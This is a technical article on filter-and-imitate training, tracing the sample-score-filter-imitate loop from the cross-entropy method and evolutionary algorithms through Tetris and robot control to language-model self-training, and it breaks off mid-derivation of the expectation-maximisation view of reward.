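# Filter-and-imitate training and its repeated reinvention, from the cross-entropy method to expert iteration and language models

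## The loop of sampling, scoring and imitating

Filter-and-imitate training is a family of machine-learning methods in which a system improves by copying the best of its own attempts. The system produces many attempts at random, a scoring rule grades them, and the system then learns to produce more attempts like the ones that scored well. Engineers have used the idea to estimate the probability of rare failures, to tune robot arms, to train game-playing programs and to improve language models at mathematics. One round has four steps:

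1. Sample: draw a batch of outputs from the current model.
2. Score: give each output a number.
3. Filter: keep the outputs with the best scores, or give them more weight than the rest.
4. Imitate: train the model to make the kept outputs more probable.

A language model might write 32 solutions to a problem, of which a checker accepts five. The model is then trained on those five as if a teacher had written them. The newly trained model produces the samples for the next round.

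Researchers have published this loop many times since the 1990s, usually under a new name and often with a new derivation. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, noted that the principle "appears under many names" and studied it as success conditioning. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, described a very similar four-step recipe for language models and refused to give it a "cutesy, impenetrable four letter acronym".

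### Policies, rewards and likelihood

A policy is the probability distribution from which a system draws its actions, programs or answers. The policy $\pi$ assigns probability $\pi(y)$ to an output $y$, or $\pi(y \mid x)$ when the output responds to a prompt $x$. A reward $r(y)$ is the number that the scoring rule assigns to a sample $y$. A binary reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the policy's pass rate is then its overall chance of success, as in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026).

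The log-likelihood of a sample is $\log \pi(y)$, the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives it. The probability of several independent samples is a product, which the logarithm turns into a sum. Maximum-likelihood fitting chooses the policy that gives the data the greatest total log-likelihood. If the data are eight copies of answer A and two of answer B, a policy that gives A probability $a$ and B probability $1-a$ has log-likelihood $8\log a + 2\log(1-a)$, which is largest at $a = 0.8$. So a policy that can represent any distribution reproduces the frequencies in the data. A neural network only approximates them, because it uses the same parameters for every prompt. For a text, $\log \pi(y)$ is a sum with one term per token (a word or piece of a word), so the fitting is the same next-token training that language models get on human writing.

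Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one distribution $q$ lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{\pi(y)}.$$

The divergence between $q$ and $\pi$ is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Splitting the logarithm gives $\sum q \log q - \sum q \log \pi$, and only the second sum depends on $\pi$. Choosing $\pi$ to minimise the divergence from $q$ therefore maximises the average log-likelihood of samples drawn from $q$. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this likelihood view to cover both ordinary text training and reinforcement learning with one loss.

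### What the imitation step copies

Take a binary reward and a filter that keeps every success. The chance of drawing output $y$ and then keeping it is $\pi(y)\,r(y)$. The chance of keeping a sample at all is the pass rate $p$. Among the kept samples, then, $y$ turns up with probability

$$\pi^{+}(y) = \frac{\pi(y)\,r(y)}{p}, \qquad p = \sum_{y'} \pi(y')\,r(y').$$

The success-conditioned distribution $\pi^{+}$ is the policy's distribution restricted to samples that pass the filter and rescaled to sum to one. Since the kept samples are draws from $\pi^{+}$, maximum-likelihood fitting on them moves the new policy toward $\pi^{+}$, and with enough samples and a flexible enough model, the new policy matches it. Equivalently, Russo describes $\pi^{+}$ as the policy with the smallest next-action prediction loss on successful attempts.

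The formula only moves probability among outputs the policy can already produce, so an output with probability zero stays at zero. If $p = 0$, there is nothing to fit. Davis and Recht conclude that a base model must already solve some of the problems before training on its correct answers alone can help.

Games and robots call for a version that works one decision at a time. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the chance of eventual success after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $V(s)$ be the chance of success from $s$ when the policy chooses the action. By Bayes' rule, as Brun and Sun (2026) show in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, the new policy is

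$$\pi^{+}(a \mid s) = \pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}.$$

An action with twice the average chance of success becomes twice as probable. But when the environment is itself random, some attempts succeed by luck, and Russo points out that a policy can imitate the actions in those attempts but not the luck. Text generation avoids this problem because nothing random happens between the choice of one token and the next.

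### Two correct answers and ten samples

Suppose a policy can answer a question correctly in two ways. It gives answer A with probability 0.08, answer B with probability 0.02, and wrong answers with probability 0.90, so its pass rate is 0.10. Exact imitation of the correct answers divides their probabilities by 0.10, so A rises to 0.8, B rises to 0.2, and wrong answers fall to 0. The pass rate rises from 10% to 100% in one round, but A is still four times as likely as B because the filter accepts both equally.

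In practice, each round uses a finite batch. With 10 samples, the chance that B never appears is $0.98^{10}$, or about 82%. About 35% of batches contain no correct answer, which leaves nothing to imitate, so the policy doesn't change. Another 47% or so contain A but not B. Fitting such a batch exactly gives A probability 1 and B probability 0, so later rounds never sample B. The reward doesn't show this loss, because a policy that always answers A scores 100%, the same as the mixture of 0.8 A and 0.2 B. A batch would need 149 samples to bring the chance of missing B below 5%.

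Each kept sample has a one-in-five chance of being B, so B's average share over many runs stays at 0.2. In a single run, the share changes randomly from round to round, and if it reaches zero it stays there. If the loop goes on long enough with small batches and exact fitting, one answer replaces the other, with A winning in four fifths of runs and B in the remaining fifth. The same arithmetic describes genetic drift in population genetics.

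Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, derived a general formula for the danger in GRPO, a related method that scores each answer against the others sampled for the same prompt and learns nothing when all the scores agree. Let correct answers have total probability $\mu$ and let the rare ones among them have probability $\tau$. A group of $N$ samples then changes the model while missing the rare answers with probability

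$$(1-\tau)^N - (\mu-\tau)^N - (1-\mu)^N.$$

In the example, this risk is 14% with two samples, 47% with ten, 55% with twenty and 13% with a hundred. It is greatest for medium-sized batches because they are big enough to contain a success but too small to contain both kinds of success. Plyusov and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated a policy over 128,000 actions, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of correct actions rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes it became concentrated on a small fraction of them.

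A neural network never gives an output a probability of exactly zero, so in principle a lost answer could return. Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026) tested this in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, using a toy policy over 300 responses that included two groups of equally correct ones, with 8, 16 or 32 samples per update. The groups' probabilities diverged even when they started out identical. In 832 of 900 runs, one group became so rare within 1,000 steps that a batch contained fewer than one example of it on average. Only 2.6% of those runs recovered in the next 200 updates. The updates were GRPO-style and also pushed wrong answers down, so the percentages do not carry over to pure imitation, but the cause does because both methods learn from small batches of their own output.

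### Four choices

Published versions of the loop differ mainly in four choices. The first is what the system samples. In the cross-entropy method, an early version from simulation and optimisation, a sample can be a whole vector of controller settings. The engineer runs the controller with each vector, scores the result and fits a new bell curve to the better vectors. Here the distribution over settings serves as the policy. Other versions sample single actions, such as moves in a game. Program synthesis and language-model training usually sample a complete program or text and score it at the end.

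The samples can come from the policy alone, from the policy combined with search, or from a different model. In expert iteration, as Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Beyond Human Data*, a policy combined with search acts as the expert, and the plain policy learns to imitate it. The first two categories can overlap. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) counts both AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that imitates its own tree search, and STaR, a language-model method that trains on reasoning with correct final answers, as expert iteration. On that reading, drawing samples and discarding the wrong ones is a simple kind of search. In *Llama 2*, Touvron and colleagues (2023) used a different model for sampling. They sampled only from their largest chat model, with 70 billion parameters, and trained the smaller ones on the results. In such a case, as Song and colleagues show, the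 student fits the success-conditioned distribution of the model that produced the samples.

The filter can be a hard cut or a weight. Stulp and Sigaud (2012), in *Path Integral Policy Improvement with Covariance Matrix Adaptation*, set the two side by side for robot control. With a hard cut, the best $K_e$ of $K$ samples each get weight $1/K_e$ and the others get zero. With a soft weight, a sample of cost $S$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{-S/\lambda}$, and as $\lambda$ shrinks nearly all the weight moves to the cheapest sample. Hard cuts vary too. Some keep every correct answer, some keep a fixed top share of the batch, and some keep the single best answer to each prompt. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) used the last kind, with 2,048 prompts per round and 32 responses to each. All of these fit one formula. If the filter gives sample $y$ a weight $w(y)$, the imitation step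 aims at

$$q(y) = \frac{w(y)\,\pi(y)}{\sum_{y'} w(y')\,\pi(y')},$$

and a weight of 1 for successes and 0 for failures brings back $\pi^{+}$.

Lastly, designers choose how often to draw new samples. Some methods draw one batch and stop, others repeat the loop a few times, and at the extreme, some draw new samples after every small parameter change. Russo shows that with binary rewards, this last case is the same as REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, apart from the step size.

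Repetition matters most when actions differ only slightly in how often they succeed. Russo gives the example of two slot-machine arms that pay out with probability 0.495 and 0.505, and a policy that starts by pulling each half the time. One exact round raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, which closes 1% of the gap to always pulling the better arm. Each round multiplies the odds of pulling that arm by 0.505/0.495, so the policy takes about 230 rounds to choose it 99% of the time. Brun and Sun prove that, for a broad class of problems, repeated exact rounds converge to the best policy among the actions that had some probability at the start.

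When the loop repeats, each round of training can start from the original model or from the one trained in the previous round. Singh and colleagues start from the original model each time and train it on the newest samples, to limit drift away from its general abilities. STaR also starts from the original model, but *AdaSTaR* (2025) reports that most methods based on STaR continue training the model from the previous round.

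### Names, fields and years

The table lists the main names by date. Most of the entries appear in the related-work discussion by Singh and colleagues. The robot-control and evolutionary entries come largely from Stulp and Sigaud, and the entries for methods that condition on a desired return come largely from Russo.

| Name | Field | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy method | Rare-event simulation, then optimisation | late 1990s |
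| Expectation-maximisation for reinforcement learning | Reinforcement-learning theory | 1997 |
| Covariance matrix adaptation (CMA-ES) | Evolutionary optimisation | 2001 |
| Reward-weighted regression | Robot control | 2007 |
| Policy improvement with path integrals (PI²) | Robot control | 2010 |
| Iterative maximum likelihood | Semantic parsing, machine translation | 2016 |
| Expert iteration, AlphaGo Zero | Game playing | 2017 |
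| Upside-down reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | 2019 |
| Decision Transformer | Reinforcement learning from recorded data | 2021 |
| Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR) | Language-model reasoning | 2022 |
| Reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT) | Language-model alignment | 2023 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) | Language-model reasoning and chat | 2023 |
| Reinforced self-training (ReST, ReST-EM) | Translation, mathematics, code | 2023 |
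| Success conditioning | Reinforcement-learning theory | 2026 |

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* credits rejection-sampling fine-tuning, "with several variants", to four papers, all from 2023. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) treats RFT, ReST and ReST-EM as a single line of work. Poor documentation may partly explain why so many similar papers appeared in 2023. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) ranks rejection sampling among the most widely used and least documented methods for training models on preferences, with no standard implementation.

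### When two methods are the same loop

Methods with different names and derivations can have nearly the same update, so a fair comparison has to look at what the update does to the samples. Stulp and Sigaud found that the cross-entropy method, CMA-ES and PI² rest on very different principles yet have "almost identical parameter update rules". Brun and Sun report a similar match between success conditioning and reward-weighted regression.

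Two methods are versions of the same loop if both meet four conditions. The samples come from the distribution under training, with or without help from search. The filter gives each sample a nonnegative weight that never falls as the score rises. The update is a maximum-likelihood fit to the weighted samples, so its target is the distribution $q$ above. The fitted distribution then produces the next batch. The two methods may still differ in how they meet each condition, in which case they are not the same algorithm.

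Several well-known methods are borderline cases. The smaller Llama 2 models fail the first condition because they learned from a larger model's samples. GRPO fails the condition on weights because it gives negative weight to answers that score below their group's average, and training makes those answers less probable. REINFORCE also fails if failures score −1 instead of 0. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong et al., 2025) describes that version as combining fine-tuning on the positive samples with "unlearning" on the negative ones. RFT in its original form runs the loop only once. Decision Transformer learns from recorded attempts and takes the desired return as an input, so the filtering happens when the model is used rather than during training. Tree search is the hardest case to classify. AlphaGo Zero has no separate filter, and the implicit weight on a move is the probability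 that the search gives it divided by the probability that the policy gave it beforehand. Whether that weight rises with the true value of the move depends on how good the search is.

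## The cross-entropy method and its evolutionary relatives

The cross-entropy method began as a way to estimate the probabilities of rare events. In 1997 Reuven Rubinstein, an applied probabilist at the Technion in Israel, published an adaptive algorithm for doing this in complex random networks. By 1999 he had simplified it and found that, with one term removed, it also solved hard optimisation problems. The optimisation version is almost the simplest form of filter-and-imitate training, and the original estimation problem explains why it works.

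### Rare events and importance sampling

*A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (De Boer, Kroese and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of a telecommunications system that rarely rejects a call. An engineer could estimate the rejection rate by simulating the system under normal conditions and counting the rejections, but might wait a long time for the first one.

Let $X$ be the random inputs to one simulation, with probability density $f(x;u)$, where $u$ is a list of parameters such as average call lengths. Let $S(X)$ be a score that measures how badly the run went. The engineer wants

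$$\ell = P(S(X) \ge \gamma)$$

for some high threshold $\gamma$. Simple counting over $N$ runs gives an estimate whose relative error, its standard deviation divided by $\ell$, is about $1/\sqrt{N\ell}$. For a one-in-a-million event, Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn (2013), in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, calculate that a relative error of 1% takes ten billion runs.

Importance sampling reduces this cost. The engineer simulates from a different density $g$, under which failures are common, and corrects for the change by giving each run the weight $W(x) = f(x;u)/g(x)$, called the likelihood ratio. If $g$ makes an outcome a thousand times more probable than it really is, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is the average weight of the failed runs, with successful runs counted as zero:

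$$\hat\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I\{S(X_i)\ge\gamma\}\,W(X_i),$$

where $I\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

The method works well only with a good choice of $g$. The best possible choice is the original density restricted to failures and rescaled:

$$g^*(x) = \frac{I\{S(x)\ge\gamma\}\,f(x;u)}{\ell}.$$

Under $g^*$ every sample contributes exactly $\ell$ to the average, so a single run would give the answer with no error. $g^*$ is the success-conditioned distribution of the previous section, except that "success" here means that the simulated system failed. But the formula for $g^*$ contains $\ell$, the number the engineer is trying to find.

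### Deriving the update

A practical method has to settle for a density that a computer can easily sample from, so it looks for the member $f(\cdot\,;v)$ of the original parametric family that best stands in for $g^*$. Rubinstein's 1997 algorithm chose $v$ to minimise the variance of the estimate, which generally requires a complicated numerical search. The 1999 version instead minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence from $g^*$ to $f(\cdot\,;v)$. As the previous section showed, this means maximising the average log-likelihood of samples from $g^*$:

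$$v^* = \arg\max_v \int \frac{I\{S(x)\ge\gamma\}\,f(x;u)}{\ell}\,\ln f(x;v)\,dx.$$

The unknown $\ell$ is now only a constant factor, and a constant factor doesn't affect where the maximum lies, so it drops out. What remains is an average over ordinary simulations. If the samples come from some other member $f(\cdot\,;w)$ of the family, the likelihood ratio corrects for that too, and the problem becomes

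$$\hat v = \arg\max_v \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I\{S(X_i)\ge\gamma\}\,\frac{f(X_i;u)}{f(X_i;w)}\,\ln f(X_i;v).$$

This is weighted maximum-likelihood fitting, and for many common distributions the solution is a weighted average. For example, if each input has an exponential distribution, its new mean is its weighted average over the runs that passed the threshold.

If failures are very rare, no run in the first batch passes the threshold $\gamma$, and there is nothing to fit. The method therefore starts with an easier, temporary threshold $\gamma_t$, set so that only the best-scoring share $\rho$ of the batch reaches it. This share, called the elite fraction, is typically between 0.01 and 0.1. Fitting to the elite samples makes high scores more common, so the same rule gives a higher threshold in the next round. Once the threshold reaches $\gamma$, the method estimates $\ell$ from a last,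 larger batch.

De Boer and colleagues tried this on a network of five links with random lengths averaging 0.25, 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, to estimate the probability that the shortest path across the network was at least 2. With 1,000 samples per round and $\rho = 0.1$, the threshold rose from 0.575 to 1.032, 1.502, 1.917 and finally 2. The fitted average of the first link rose from 0.25 to 1.692, while that of the third rose only from 0.1 to 0.129. The method had therefore identified which links need to be long for the shortest path to be long. A final batch of 100,000 samples gave a probability of 0.0000134 with a relative error of 3%, in 3 seconds. Simple counting needed 100 million samples and about 6,350 seconds to reach the same relative error.

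The savings are less dependable when there are many parameters to fit. Kroese and colleagues used the method to estimate the probability of getting at least 48 heads from 80 biased coins, each with a one-in-ten chance of heads. The true value is about $8.1 \times 10^{-28}$, but the cross-entropy method, using 50,000 draws to fit its parameters, estimated $3 \times 10^{-28}$. When they instead fitted the parameters to 10,000 draws taken almost directly from $g^*$ by another technique, the estimate was $7.96 \times 10^{-28}$. Because the coins are identical, the ideal parameters are all equal, but those fitted to small elite samples varied widely around the right value.

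### From estimation to optimisation

Finding the best solution to a problem by random guessing is also a kind of rare event. If only one of $2^{100}$ possible solutions is best, a random guess will almost never hit it. A method that keeps raising the threshold and refitting will gradually make the best solutions common, and nobody has to specify in advance how high the threshold can go.

The only important change is that the update drops the likelihood ratio. In estimation, the starting parameters $u$ describe the real system, so the ratio is needed to correct for sampling from a different distribution. In optimisation, $u$ is just a convenient place to start, such as a fair coin flip for every bit, so each round can treat the latest distribution as its new starting point without correcting back to $u$.

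A small example shows the effect of the likelihood ratio. Take two bits, each with probability 1/2 of being 1, and keep every pair with at least one 1. The three acceptable pairs are equally likely, and each bit is 1 in two of them, so the first fit raises both probabilities to 2/3. With the likelihood ratio, later rounds stay at 2/3, because the target is still the original distribution restricted to acceptable pairs. Without it, a second round under the same rule gives 3/4, then 4/5, then 5/6, and the probabilities approach 1. They drift because the model draws the two bits independently, so it cannot exactly represent the distribution over acceptable pairs, and each refit adds to the error. A model that could represent any distribution would stop changing after one round, since filtering again by the same rule would remove nothing.

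For estimation, this drift would be harmful, because the pairs 01 and 10 would become rare in the samples while still counting towards the answer. For optimisation, it usually helps the search to settle. The update without the ratio is

$$\hat v_t = \arg\max_v \sum_{i:\,S(X_i)\ge\hat\gamma_t} \ln f(X_i;v),$$

which, as De Boer and colleagues point out, is ordinary maximum-likelihood fitting on the elite samples alone. It meets all four of the conditions for filter-and-imitate training. The estimation version does not quite meet them, because the likelihood ratio can give two samples with the same score different weights.

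### Decoding ten bits

The tutorial illustrates the update with a guessing game. The hidden string is the ten-bit 1111100000, and a black box returns the number of positions in which a guess matches it. The method keeps one probability per bit, each starting at 0.5. Each round, it draws 50 strings with $\rho = 0.1$ and sets each bit's new probability to the share of elite strings that have a 1 in that position.

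| Round | Threshold | Probability of a 1 in each of the ten positions |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.5 in every position |
| 1 | 7 | 0.6, 0.4, 0.8, 0.4, 1, 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.8, 0.8, 1, 0.8, 1, 0, 0, 0.4, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The second round's probabilities imply that its elite strings matched the hidden string in 9.0 positions on average. Since the threshold was also 9, each elite string contained exactly one mistake. But the mistakes were in different positions, so most of the elite strings had the correct bit at every position. Multiplying the ten probabilities gives the new distribution a 31% chance of producing the correct string, compared with about 0.1% at the start. In the third round there were enough perfect strings to fill the elite, and the search ended after 150 guesses.

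This problem is easy, since eleven well-chosen guesses would solve it, but the same update also worked on harder ones. In a constructed problem with a known answer, it found the best way to split a 400-node network into two groups in under 23 rounds. For the travelling-salesman problem, the update sets the probability of going from one city to another equal to the share of elite tours that do so. On 13 benchmark maps with 17 to 71 cities, the average tour was 0% to 2.9% longer than the best one known.

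De Boer and colleagues also tried weighting each elite sample by its score, which sometimes sped up the search. Much steeper weights, such as high powers of the score or exponential weights, made the search more likely to get stuck in a poor solution.

### Premature convergence and added noise

The method's characteristic weakness is that it can get stuck. In the table above, four of the ten bits were already fixed at 0 or 1 after the first round, and all four happened to be right. If the elite strings had all shared a wrong bit, that bit would have stayed wrong. Unlike losing answer B in the previous section, which did not reduce the reward, losing a bit value here can prevent the method from reaching the best score.

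One remedy, smoothing, moves only part of the way to the new fit:

$$\hat v_t = \alpha\,\hat w_t + (1-\alpha)\,\hat v_{t-1},$$

where $\hat w_t$ is the fit to the elite samples. De Boer and colleagues found that values of $\alpha$ between 0.4 and 0.9 worked best. As long as $\alpha$ is below 1, a bit that starts at 0.5 never reaches exactly 0 or 1.

With continuous parameters the problem takes a different form. Suppose the samples come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the score rises without limit as the parameter increases. The top 10% of samples have a mean of 1.75, so fitting the next distribution to them moves the search in the right direction. But their standard deviation is only 0.41, because they all come from one tail. The next step is therefore only 0.41 times as long, and each later step shrinks by the same factor. The search stops about 3 units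 from where it started, even though the score is still rising there.

The noisy cross-entropy method prevents this by adding a constant to the variance after each fit. In the example, adding 4 each time keeps the standard deviation near 2.2, and the mean moves almost 4 units per round as long as the slope continues. But the search never narrows to a precise answer, so some versions reduce the noise over time.

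### The same updates in evolutionary computation

Researchers in evolutionary computation were working on similar methods in the 1990s. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, selects the fitter ones, and recombines and mutates them to produce new candidates, so the population implicitly stores statistics about what works. *Population-Based Incremental Learning* (Baluja, 1994) introduced PBIL, which makes these statistics explicit as a list of probabilities, one per bit, and uses them to generate each new population. Baluja compared PBIL and several extensions with a standard genetic algorithm on twelve problems.

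In its basic form PBIL finds the best string $x^*$ in each batch and moves every probability a small step towards it:

$$p_j \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,p_j + \eta\,x^*_j.$$

This is the smoothed cross-entropy update for bits, with $\alpha = \eta$ and an elite of one string. PBIL usually takes small steps, often with $\eta$ around 0.1, while the cross-entropy method usually takes large steps towards the average of several strings. Some versions of PBIL also move away from the worst string, which falls outside filter-and-imitate training as defined here.

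The univariate marginal distribution algorithm, or UMDA, is closer still. It grew out of *From recombination of genes to the estimation of distributions I. Binary parameters* (Mühlenbein and Paaß, 1996), which gave the wider family its name, estimation-of-distribution algorithms. UMDA selects the better strings and sets each bit's probability to the share of selected strings with a 1 in that position. When it selects a fixed top share of the batch, its update is identical to the unsmoothed cross-entropy update for bits. On the guessing game, the two methods would produce the same table if they used the same random numbers and tie-breaking rule.

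UMDA's update applies only to a model of independent bits, while the cross-entropy derivation gives an update for any family of distributions that can be fitted by maximum likelihood, including the city-to-city probabilities used for tours. Later estimation-of-distribution algorithms also moved to richer models that capture dependencies between bits. A model of independent bits misses these dependencies. If 00 and 11 are both excellent and the elite contains equal numbers of each, the fit gives both bits a probability of 1/2, and about half of the next batch consists of 01 and 10.

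CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, works on continuous parameters. Hansen and Ostermeier published the standard version in 2001. Like the cross-entropy method with a bell curve, it samples, ranks and moves the mean towards the better samples. If all selected samples get equal weight, the new mean is the same in both methods, but the rule for the spread differs in several ways:

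- The usual cross-entropy version fits a separate variance to each parameter. CMA-ES fits a full covariance matrix, so it can stretch the search along a diagonal, for instance when two parameters need to rise together.
- CMA-ES measures the spread of the selected samples around the old mean, while the cross-entropy method measures it around the new one. On the endless slope above, this changes the next standard deviation from 0.41 to 1.8, so the search speeds up instead of stalling.
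- CMA-ES blends the new covariance with the old one. It has to, because ten selected samples cannot determine a full covariance matrix for 21 parameters.
- CMA-ES also adjusts the overall step size separately, using a record of recent moves. The cross-entropy method has no equivalent.

Stulp and Sigaud found a close match between the two methods, but the methods differ in the parts of CMA-ES that protect it from premature convergence.

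### The Tetris record

Researchers used Tetris to compare these methods with mainstream reinforcement learning. The standard board has 20 rows and 10 columns, which allows about $2^{200}$ configurations, and the score is the number of lines cleared before the board fills up. Most programs compute a few features, such as the number of covered holes, for the board that would result from each possible placement of the current piece. They choose the placement with the highest weighted sum of features, so learning to play means finding good weights.

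Reinforcement-learning researchers mostly used a value function, choosing the weights so that the sum would predict the future score. The cross-entropy method instead draws complete sets of weights, plays with each, and refits its bell curve to the sets that cleared the most lines, without predicting the score. The table follows the histories in *Approximate Dynamic Programming Finally Performs Well in the Game of Tetris* (Gabillon, Ghavamzadeh and Scherrer, 2013) and *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning* (Algorta and Şimşek, 2019). Some results come from *Improvements on Learning Tetris with Cross Entropy* (Thiery and Scherrer, 2009).

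| Year | Method | Features | Average lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Value function (value iteration) | Two | 30–40 |
| 1996 | Value function (λ-policy iteration) | Bertsekas | 3,200 |
| 2001 | Natural policy gradient | Bertsekas | 6,800 |
| 2003 | Weights set by hand | Dellacherie | 5.2 million |
| 2006 | Value function (linear programming) | Bertsekas | 4,700 |
| 2006 | Noisy cross-entropy | Bertsekas | 350,000 |
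| 2009 | Noisy cross-entropy | Dellacherie | 17 million |
| 2009 | Noisy cross-entropy | Dellacherie plus two | 35 million |
| 2009 | CMA-ES | Dellacherie plus two | 35 million |
| 2013 | Classification-based policy iteration | Dellacherie plus three | 51 million |

The Bertsekas features are mainly column heights and the differences between neighbouring columns. Pierre Dellacherie devised six others, including the height at which a piece lands and the depth of narrow wells. Scores from different papers are only roughly comparable. For example, Dellacherie's program clears about 660,000 lines under the original rules and 5.2 million under the simplified rules that most researchers use.

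Szita and Lőrincz achieved the result of 350,000 lines. In each round they drew 100 sets of 21 weights, played one game with each set, and kept the best ten. They ran the method once each with no noise, constant noise and decreasing noise. The three runs took about a month in total, and the one with decreasing noise scored highest.

Thiery and Scherrer wrote a faster simulator and repeated each of the three experiments ten times. Without noise, the runs stopped improving after about 20 rounds, at between 100 and 3,000 lines. With constant noise, all ten runs reached between 100,000 and 200,000 lines. With decreasing noise, they ended between 5,000 and 250,000, so the best result in the original experiments probably came from a lucky run of a less reliable method. The results without noise were no better than those value-function methods had achieved with the same features, so the cross-entropy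 method's famous advantage in Tetris depended on the noise added to prevent premature convergence.

When Thiery and Scherrer played more than one game with each set of weights, the search needed fewer rounds but the final programs were no better, even though a single game is a noisy measure of how well a set of weights plays. The standard deviation of a Tetris score is about as large as its mean, so even an average over 30 games is uncertain by 37% either way.

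The increase from 350,000 to 35 million lines came mostly from better features. Thiery and Scherrer used the same algorithm with Dellacherie's six features and reached 17 million lines, about three times the score of Dellacherie's own hand-set weights. Adding two new features, the depth of holes and the number of rows containing them, doubled the score. A program built this way won the Tetris event of the 2008 Reinforcement Learning Competition.

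Gabillon and colleagues suspected that in Tetris a good policy is simpler to represent than an accurate prediction of the score. To test this, they used classification-based policy iteration, which trains a classifier to pick the moves that do best in short simulated continuations. Averaged over 100 runs, it reached 21 million lines with 256 million simulated moves, while the cross-entropy method reached 20 million lines with 1.7 billion moves, over six times as many. The cross-entropy method needs more moves because it scores each candidate by playing complete games, and good players' games last a very long time. The best single policy from classification-based policy iteration cleared 51 million lines, compared with 31 million and 36 million for Thiery and Scherrer's two best programs when replayed over 10,000 games.

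This was a real gain in efficiency, but the newer method relied partly on the older ones. It used CMA-ES to train its classifier, and it took its practice positions from games played by one of the programs that Thiery and Scherrer had trained with the cross-entropy method. The count of 256 million moves does not include training that program. Searching for a policy directly also does not fully explain the high scores, since the natural policy gradient does the same and reached only 6,800 lines.

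### Policy search and planning

Researchers had used the method in reinforcement learning before the Tetris work. In *The Cross Entropy method for Fast Policy Search* (2003), Mannor, Rubinstein and Gat used it to fit policies in two ways.

In the first, the method samples actions. A table holds the probability of each action in each situation, and the program uses it to generate many complete attempts at a task. It then finds the elite attempts and updates the table:

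$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\text{elite attempts that took action } a \text{ in situation } s}{\text{elite attempts that visited situation } s}.$$

This credits every action in a good attempt, including the bad actions. For example, an attempt might wander at the start of a maze and then head straight for the exit. Mannor and colleagues therefore scored each situation separately, counting only the rewards from that point on, and gave each situation its own elite threshold. In a maze of 20 by 20 squares, with 1,000 attempts per round and an elite of 3%, the program found the best route within five to ten rounds.

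The same scheme works with a neural network in place of the table. *Cross-Entropy Method (CEM)*, a page in the documentation for the reinforcement-learning library skrl, describes a program that keeps the episodes whose total reward passes a chosen percentile and trains the network on the actions in them.

The other approach samples the parameters of a policy, as in Tetris. Mannor and colleagues applied it to a shop that must decide how much stock to order. The policy was one number per product, the level to which the shop should restock. The program drew candidate levels at random, simulated their costs and refitted the distribution to the cheapest ones. With seven products, the resulting policy cost 0.1% more than the best policy of this kind that a much slower search found. The approach needs no gradients, so it can handle whole-number settings and abrupt rules that a policy-gradient method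 could not.

However, sampling parameters requires more samples as the number of parameters grows. De Boer and colleagues recommend a batch several times larger than the number of fitted parameters, which is feasible for the 21 weights of a Tetris program but not for a network with a billion. Sampling actions or outputs avoids this problem because a single attempt then provides a training signal for the whole network.

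A third use is in robot control, where the method plans actions instead of learning a lasting policy. The robot needs a model, built from known physics or learned from data, that predicts the result of an action. At each moment, the planner draws a few hundred action sequences from a bell curve, predicts where each would lead, and refits the curve to the best ones. After several rounds, the robot carries out the first action of the resulting plan, observes what happened, and plans again. For an arm with seven joints and a plan of twelve steps, the curve covers only 84 numbers, few enough for the method to handle well.

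Replanning lets the robot correct for surprises, but it has to repeat the whole search before every action. The planner also needs an accurate model. If a learned model wrongly predicts an excellent result for a strange movement, the filter will favour that movement, and each refit will make it more common in the next batch.

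## Imitation weighted by reward in robot control and reinforcement learning

The cross-entropy method gives every sample above its threshold the same weight and ignores the rest. A related family of methods keeps all the samples and gives more weight to the better ones. These methods developed mainly in robot control, where attempts are slow and can damage the robot, so discarding most of them is wasteful.

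### Reward as a probability

The mathematical argument behind the family comes from Dayan and Hinton's *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning* (1997). Gradient methods normally have to take small steps to be safe, but the relative payoff procedure, a learning rule from 1989, can change a policy's parameters by a large amount in one step. Dayan and Hinton showed that this rule is a form of expectation-maximisation, and used that to find conditions under which the large steps are guaranteed to increase the average reward.

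Expectation-maximisation is a method for fitting a statistical model when part of the data is hidden. It first works out how probable each possible hidden value is, given the visible data and the current model. It then refits the model using those probabilities and repeats both steps.

To apply it to rewards, suppose that every reward lies between 0 and 1. Imagine that after the policy draws an output $y$, a biased coin comes up "success" with probability $r(y)$. The overall chance of success is then the expected reward:

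$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,r(y).$$

The coin's result, "success", is the visible data, and the output that led to it is hidden. Learning then means finding the parameters $\theta$ that make success most probable.

Let $q$ be any probability distribution over outputs, and let $\theta'$ be the new parameters. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ gives

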